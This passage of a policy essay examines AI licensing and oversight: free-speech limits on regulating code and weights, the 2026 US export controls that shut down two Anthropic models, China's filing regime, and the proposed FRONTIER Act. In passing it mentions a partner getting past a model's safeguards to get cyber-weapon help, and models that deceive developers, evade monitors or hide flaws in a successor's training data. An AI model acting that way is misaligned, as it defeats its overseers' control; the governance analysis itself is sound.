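They consider the lack of reliable tests perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong and can estimate how often it will. With frontier AI, some possible harms have never happened. Safety testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to try what people have already imagined. Banking had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators tested whether lenders could survive bad conditions but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

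Enforcement is difficult even in established systems. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop. A US law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not veto new ones. The law added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that drugs work. Regulators might likewise learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this approach, the worst harm could come before anyone has learned enough.

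Some conditions for licensing have improved since 2024, though the problem of measurement remains. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, a manageable number, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can observe AI research closely if the company lets them in.

The comparison with aircraft has a similar problem. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the FAA certifies a design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The second step is simple for AI because every copy of a model's weights is identical, but certifying the design is difficult because a model, unlike the elevator's code generator, has no written rules to check. Amodei's analogy therefore supports giving the government power to ground a dangerous model, but not the assumption that an examiner would have evidence as good as in aviation for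 using that power. Mark and Scher also cite nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, and must include features that prevent accidents. This matches the split between training and release better than aviation does.

### Whether code and models count as speech

In the United States, a licence must also survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the most detailed analysis of this question, Mark and Scher think that licensing would probably survive, though they present their analysis as a starting point. Scher works at MIRI, so they are sympathetic to strict limits.

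The closest precedent is from the early 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish a program he had written. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also found the restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* explains that the government had loosened the rules by then and that the case ended without a final appellate verdict.

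Mark and Scher distinguish an AI system's training code from its weights. Courts would probably protect the code as speech, because engineers read, discuss and teach training algorithms. They would probably not protect the weights, which are trillions of numbers used to instruct a machine, because nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the same distinction.

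Legal writers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects language models. An article in Lawfare argues that the models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, holds that a model's output is speech, not conduct. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a safety law restricts weights because of what they can do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights.

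The distinction between speaking and acting matters most for coding agents. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, discusses David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished destroying the card, whatever the message. The government may regulate conduct that also expresses something if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts expression no more than necessary. FIRE adds that the same AI system can switch between talking and acting.

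Under this test, a rule against publishing an AI-written training script would be vulnerable, because the script is readable text about how to train a model. A rule barring an agent from launching the same script on 1,000 chips without approval would be much safer. This is fairly good news for a legislature worried about AI that builds AI, because the launch is the step that matters.

Careful drafting can also lower the risk. Courts require a rule aimed at particular content to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and they are more lenient with a rule that ignores content. A test for whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon concerns content, so it would have to meet the stricter standard. Mark and Scher think it could, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof that an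 attack was imminent. A test for whether a model evades its monitor is easier to defend. Whatever the test, the law should set clear standards, require a prompt decision, allow appeal to a court and make the government justify a refusal.

The law is not fully settled. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licence anyway. This seems sensible, since the safeguards would make the system fairer even if the courts decided that weights are not speech.

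### Secret research

A government could also try to control the ideas behind AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private researcher with no government funding. Mark and Scher consider a similar rule for AI research and find it much harder to defend than a licence.

To stop a publication, the government must show that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded in 1979, when a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But a newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

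The judge in the hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do, but the danger from a training method that might lead to dangerous AI several models later is much more speculative. Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket bans on research and would limit secrecy to specific dangers backed by strong evidence. Even this narrower secrecy would be hard to enforce, because AI research needs no rare materials and a prosecution can expose the secret in court.

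Companies can already keep their own research private, so the constitutional problem with a secrecy law would arise mainly for university researchers and for employees who want to publish. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily removed the details of its speed-up from METR's report, a step that a secrecy law would compel.

### Which agency, and how fast

No US agency has the power to license AI models, so licensing would require a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of the law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a question of the kind covered by the 2022 ruling. They also argue that the Defense Production Act, which Biden's executive order on AI relied on, is not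 a valid basis for licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defence, not to keep products off the market.

The agency would then have to write rules. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office may take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to eight months, not including drafting or the separate approval for collecting information from companies, which can take more than 200 days. At the pace of OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a laboratory could release four models in eight months.

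Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these steps. That would help the agency keep up, but the public would lose its chance to object before a rule took effect, and courts could still strike down standards that the agency had not justified. As a compromise, Congress could set the main duties and the grounds for refusing a licence in the statute, and let the agency use the faster process only to update the list of tests.

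### Refusing and withdrawing a licence

The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person or company is entitled to. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. A laboratory could probably demand a hearing before losing a licence. Emergencies are an exception, and in 1908 the Court let officials seize spoiled food and hear the owner afterwards.

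Mark and Scher mainly advise that the statute should state clearly when a developer's entitlement begins, since a laboratory may have spent a great deal before it applies. They also suggest letting licences expire, because a company has a lasting claim to a permanent licence but little claim to a one-year licence once the year is over. The agency should also record its evidence for each refusal. The Court has ruled for a landowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection, when the neighbours had given up only 15 feet. A laboratory that faced stricter terms than its competitors for no good reason could make the same complaint.

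The government had no such procedure when it shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and the public never saw the criteria. The Institute for Law & AI calls the lack of due process in such cases a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible.

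### Who objects, and what supporters answer

Most of the policy objections concern who would hold the licensing power. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that an administration could use it against a company whose models it considers "too woke" or accuses of spreading misinformation. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi reports the argument of Neil Chilson, a critic of AI licensing, that informal decisions can be even worse than formal rules because they favour companies with connections. Other critics would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation instead, or fear that licences would protect the largest firms from competition.

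Supporters of licensing mostly accept the point about arbitrary power but draw the opposite conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June shutdown had in practice created the worst form of licensing regime, one with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. On this view, the government will intervene when a model frightens it, so a statute limiting its reasons for intervening would protect companies better than no statute. Anthropic's four grounds for action are an attempt to set such limits.

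Supporters also argue that lawsuits are not enough, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. The Common Dreams article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that the law caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, and argues that this privilege makes sense only if insurance or regulation covers the harm a company does to others. It calls for licensing and independent tests before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

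These answers are weaker against an objection that Amodei raises and attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. A statute can make an examiner's decisions consistent and open to appeal. But an examiner reviewing the application for a model that writes training code could check the chips and the permissions and still not know how fast the laboratory would progress or what the next model would be like.

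## Government clearance in the United States and China

No US statute requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. In the summer of 2026, the federal government nevertheless decided when and to whom two companies could offer their newest models. China has required advance clearance for many public AI services since 2023, under published rules.

### The executive order of June 2026

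President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how many software flaws a model could find. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to their frontier models. An early draft would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and later drafts asked for 90 days of access. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry and the Trump adviser David Sacks lobbied against the earlier wording.

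Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organisations get the model, possibly well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

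The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue over a slow review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part.

The test concerns only hacking. Sacks wrote that officials meant the order only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". A model that was much better than its predecessor at AI research but no better at hacking would fall outside the order, though the two abilities may well improve together because both depend on programming.

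### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included foreigners on its own staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

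Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and the government and Anthropic gave different accounts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version, as told by Sacks. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular code base and repair its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

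Testers could have checked one of the disputed facts by giving the same code to the other models. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asking whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had evaluated them all against one standard. The government published no such comparison.

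Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that a letter of this kind doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Imposing the restriction therefore involved fewer departments than granting an exception to it normally would.

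The government lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and gave access to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 1 July.

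For two weeks the letter also restricted internal use, which most proposals for regulating releases do not cover, but it did so by nationality. Anthropic's American engineers could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 to write training code for its successor, while their Canadian colleagues could not. The letter also did not limit what an agent could do to the company's own software once an American had started it. Export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, so it is of little use to a government worried about the speed of AI research.

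### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau tells a single company that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

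Neither fits a chatbot easily. A user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The intelligence regulation also applies only to particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals.

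Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, because the rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

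The same essay considers the argument that access to a model gradually gives away its technology, because someone can train a new model on its answers and so copy some of its abilities, a process called distillation. But the export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. It is hard to see why the rules should treat distillation more strictly.

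Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department withdrew the controls Legion had challenged. The department could still use the same legal theory to control the next model, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

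### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and gave their names to officials, though no public order required the delay. Sam Altman called the restricted launch "bad news" in a public post. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the planned date, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

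The think tank argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the government had just shut down a competitor's models. OpenAI's motives are impossible to prove, but Kessler's remark supports this reading. He described the export controls as what happens to a developer that stays outside the voluntary process.

Officials finished the framework that the order called for by the deadline of 1 August. Three days later they went through it with leading companies at the White House, but they did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and leaves out open models. It does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the 30-day review, the developer stores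 the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access.

Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the limit on employees' use of a model could matter for AI that builds AI. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so staff could use a new model to work on its successor for weeks before any limit began. The review might slow internal research for a month, but it would start too late to examine that research.

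Nolan also reports complaints from smaller laboratories and from companies that publish their models' weights. They took no part in the discussions, and they fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Leaving out open models spares their makers a review, but it also means that the Chinese models that most worry US officials are not reviewed.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who had confirmed that the framework was finished: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, nearly all of them blanked out.

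On 30 October the government withheld 30 more records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them, using the official index. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories naming the partners cleared for early access. The last, a draft executive order from May, is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

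The dispute was still open in November, when The Information published *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments.

There are also doubts about the testers. Kessler attributed the analysis behind the June letter to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

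### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator.

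In China, a company first tests its model against a published technical standard. It then applies to the regulator's office in its province with the results, an account of its training data, and its lists of blocked words and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, and the national office makes the final decision. An approved service gets a filing number. A company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model registers locally through a simpler process.

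The regulator publishes a list of the services that pass. It had listed 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, so the system can handle a fair number of applicants.

The Chinese standard, issued in February 2024, later became the basis of a national one. It lists 31 risks. Eight are political, such as inciting people to subvert state power, and most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and the violation of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws 1,000 at random, and at least 900 of the model's answers must be acceptable. Of 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 285, and of 300 harmless questions, it may refuse no more than 15.

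These tests measure what a chatbot tells the public, so they would reveal little about whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and nothing about whether it can sabotage the code used to train its successor. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could let a team of AI agents design its next model without filing anything.

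It is less clear whether coding tools must be filed. A coding assistant sold to the public generates content and so falls under the Measures, but it is hard to say whether a program that writes scripts could mobilise people. Most coding assistants also answer general questions, and a cautious company would file those.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

The table separates the American export controls of June from the framework that followed.

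| | US export controls, June 2026 | US framework, from August 2026 | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None published | Classified test of hacking ability, with key terms reportedly undefined | Published standard, partly political |
| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days, then possibly a partners-only period | None in the Measures |
| Reasons given | None in the letter | Not known | The regulator publishes approvals, not reasons for refusals |
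| Appeal | A lawsuit, on narrow grounds | The order creates no enforceable rights | General administrative law |
| Room for favouritism | Officials chose the company and the exempt users | Officials help to choose the partners and keep their names secret | Officials judge political content and try out the model themselves |

A Chinese start-up can learn more about the test it will face than an American laboratory can. It can write its 2,000 questions, count the failures and retrain before it applies. Anthropic could not do this in June because nobody had said how well a model had to resist tricks.

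Published criteria make the Chinese system more predictable, but they don't make it fair. Some of them require a model to avoid criticising the government, and a company that depends on the regulator for its next approval has a strong reason not to sue over the current one. The American government has less power over what a model may say, and its courts are independent, but Congress has largely exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies. To challenge an export-control letter, a company has to show that officials went beyond the statute, not just that they judged badly.

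### Speed against arbitrary power

Discretion lets the government act quickly in an emergency. Ordinary federal rulemaking takes months, whereas the June letter took effect the same evening. If Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, even a week's delay could have given intruders time to use it. Secrecy also has some justification, because foreign intelligence services might learn from a published threshold what the best American models can do, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

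Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

These arguments support acting fast, but they don't explain the silence afterwards. Officials could have stopped the models on Friday evening and shown their evidence to Anthropic, a judge or a congressional committee the following week, as food inspectors may do after seizing spoiled food. The need to hide a hacking benchmark also doesn't explain why the names of the trusted partners are secret. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists. Keeping them secret protects the companies' business but prevents anyone else from checking the choice of partners.

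Opponents worry most about how an administration could use such a power. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that no AI model is immune to tricks that get round its safeguards, so officials could use the June grounds against any laboratory at any time. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's release while allowing a rival in which the president's family had invested to go ahead. Both cases are hypothetical, but the executive order would not prevent them.

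Anthropic's treatment lends some support to the worry. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which a government trying to punish the company would have had little reason to do. The evidence is inconclusive. With a published standard, either side could have shown whether officials had treated Anthropic differently.

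Critics disagree about the remedy. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued before the shutdown that any regulatory choke point eventually becomes a tool of political power, and that laboratories should share new models voluntarily with the testing centre. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the order's benchmark as a foundation on which Congress could build compulsory review. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are an early attempt at something similar. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within existing law, with the Commerce Department publishing the technical features that make a model subject to export control.

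The June events are a reason not to rely on voluntary testing alone. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before Fable's launch, and that they spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The US government shut the model down anyway, because the voluntary arrangement did not require officials to accept the results.

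## Reviews before a model is used or released

In a review, someone examines the model or the company's precautions and reports the findings. Unlike a licence, a review doesn't require the developer to get permission to go ahead. It therefore achieves little unless the reviewer is independent, sees the model early enough and can trigger action after a bad report. The state laws in force in 2026 leave most of these conditions to the companies.

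### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's very similar RAISE Act require large AI developers to document how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe from their most powerful models. Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional that both laws cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from its products. Both also mention loss of control over internally used models, which Ball reads as a vague but clear reference to one of the dangers of automating AI research. A laboratory whose agents write training code for its next model therefore has to consider what those agents might do inside the company.

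Neither law sets a standard for those precautions. The company chooses its own tests and safeguards and must follow the policy it has published, but nobody has to check that it does. Early drafts of both bills required audits but did not specify who would carry them out, what qualifications auditors needed or how they would stay financially independent of the companies. Legislators removed these clauses, and Ball thinks that was probably for the better.

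In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped to build itself. It was the company's first release after SB 53's transparency rules took effect. Within 24 hours the Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law and could owe millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI had published its policy voluntarily for more than two years, but the law now required the company to follow it, including its ambiguous passages. No trusted body existed to settle what those passages meant, so people argued about them online.

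### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill numbered H.R. 9925, would add outside reviewers. Six members, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to two House committees the same day. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce it again.

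The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has some basic duties. Two tiers of larger companies have additional duties, and each tier must also meet the duties of those below it.

| | Any frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | Any | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
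| Main duties | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Hire a licensed reviewer to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough |

A company has to meet both size conditions to enter a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything. Without revenue, it would stay out of both the top and middle tiers, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. King would let either condition suffice.

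Another weakness of the computing threshold is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise it but never lower it, even though the bill also directs the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms. The same restriction applies to the dollar figures. If efficiency kept doubling every nine months, then eighteen months after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with 2.5 × 10^25, and the new model would fall outside the law. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure smaller companies that the regulator's reach would not grow. King would let the threshold move both ways and would also cover any model that scores high enough on tests chosen by the Commerce Department.

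### What the bill counts as a catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help, not available publicly, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
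- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not mention automated AI R&D. If agents doubled the pace of a laboratory's research, the speed alone would not be a catastrophic risk under the bill, and a reviewer would have to connect it to one of the three items. That would be easiest for a model that hides a flaw in its successor's training data, since it would be evading its developer's control. It would be harder in the earlier example of hospitals that run out of time to replace their software. The cyberattack would count, but the danger comes from how soon many models can carry out such attacks, and the bill's definition is limited to a single incident involving one developer's model. The bill would not cover a company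 that gained too much power from a long lead.

The rules on incidents suit AI research better. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI would probably have qualified as a loss of control, although the models were unreleased.

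### What the licensed reviewers would do

The middle tier's auditor checks only that the company follows its own framework, which is roughly what Ball proposes. In the top tier, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body, also judges whether the framework and the precautions are adequate. King compares the audit to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the IVO's work to judging whether the argument holds up.

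To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

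The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The bill states that the assessment covers internal use as well as release.

The IVO would judge precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected losses from catastrophes. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $60 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 5% chance, so the result would depend largely on the choice of IVO.

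The test makes the reviewer count benefits that a test of risk alone would ignore, such as a cure that AI might find sooner. But it allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous. A model that is very good at AI research promises large benefits, so it could pass with weaker precautions than a less useful one. The people who might be harmed may also get little of the benefit.

Another difficulty is the delay before the requirement takes effect. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for a client received its licence. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, the requirement would start about 18 months after the law passed. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

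A laboratory's staff could start using a new model without waiting for the IVO. The laboratory's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but the laboratory would make that decision itself. At the pace of OpenAI's latest releases, two or three models could come into use between six-monthly reports. To reduce this problem, the bill would require an IVO to file a supplementary report within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer held, and would let the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment at any time.

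### What follows a bad report

If a report found weaknesses, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them. The IVO would then have seven days to state whether that was enough, and the developer would send the exchange to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. A developer that refused to hire an IVO, blocked its access or missed a filing could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The penalty clause doesn't list failing to fix a weakness, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when developers must take corrective action, so the effect of a bad report would depend on those rules.

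An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, or restrict particular uses or people. In the laboratory with the overnight agents, for example, an order could stop the agents from starting training runs without affecting the rest of the staff's work.

The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for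 up to ten years.

Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also apply to any model developed afterwards that was trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A laboratory therefore could not evade the order by having the suspended model write the training data for a successor. But a successor finished before the order would stay available unless the Secretary named it too.

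Under these rules, Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and he would have had to send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

This protection has two gaps. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before the final one, so a company might lose its main product for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. An administration could also give another reason for acting, such as keeping technology from foreigners, and argue that the procedure did not apply.

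The bill would also override state law by barring states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws targeted. The bill sets no later date for the override, so on a literal reading states could lose the power to enforce these laws on the day of enactment, a year before the federal duties on frameworks and audits began.

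An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden much more, and over 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The narrower clause won over some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "net-negative as written" and the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

### What a review of automated research would measure

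The bill leaves the choice of tests to the IVOs. Chan and colleagues give the most complete list of candidates for automated AI R&D, with 14 proposed measures. Several track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose agents run 200 experiments a week and staff properly check 150, leaving 50 unchecked. Six months later, the agents run 1,000 and the staff, with better tools, check 300. A reviewer who counted only the checks would see that they had doubled and report an improvement, although the number of unchecked experiments had grown from 50 to 700.

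Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them constantly, which employees would not accept. But researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors.

The table lists some of the measures, with the main difficulty of each.

| Measure | What a reviewer could learn | Main difficulty |
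|---|---|---|
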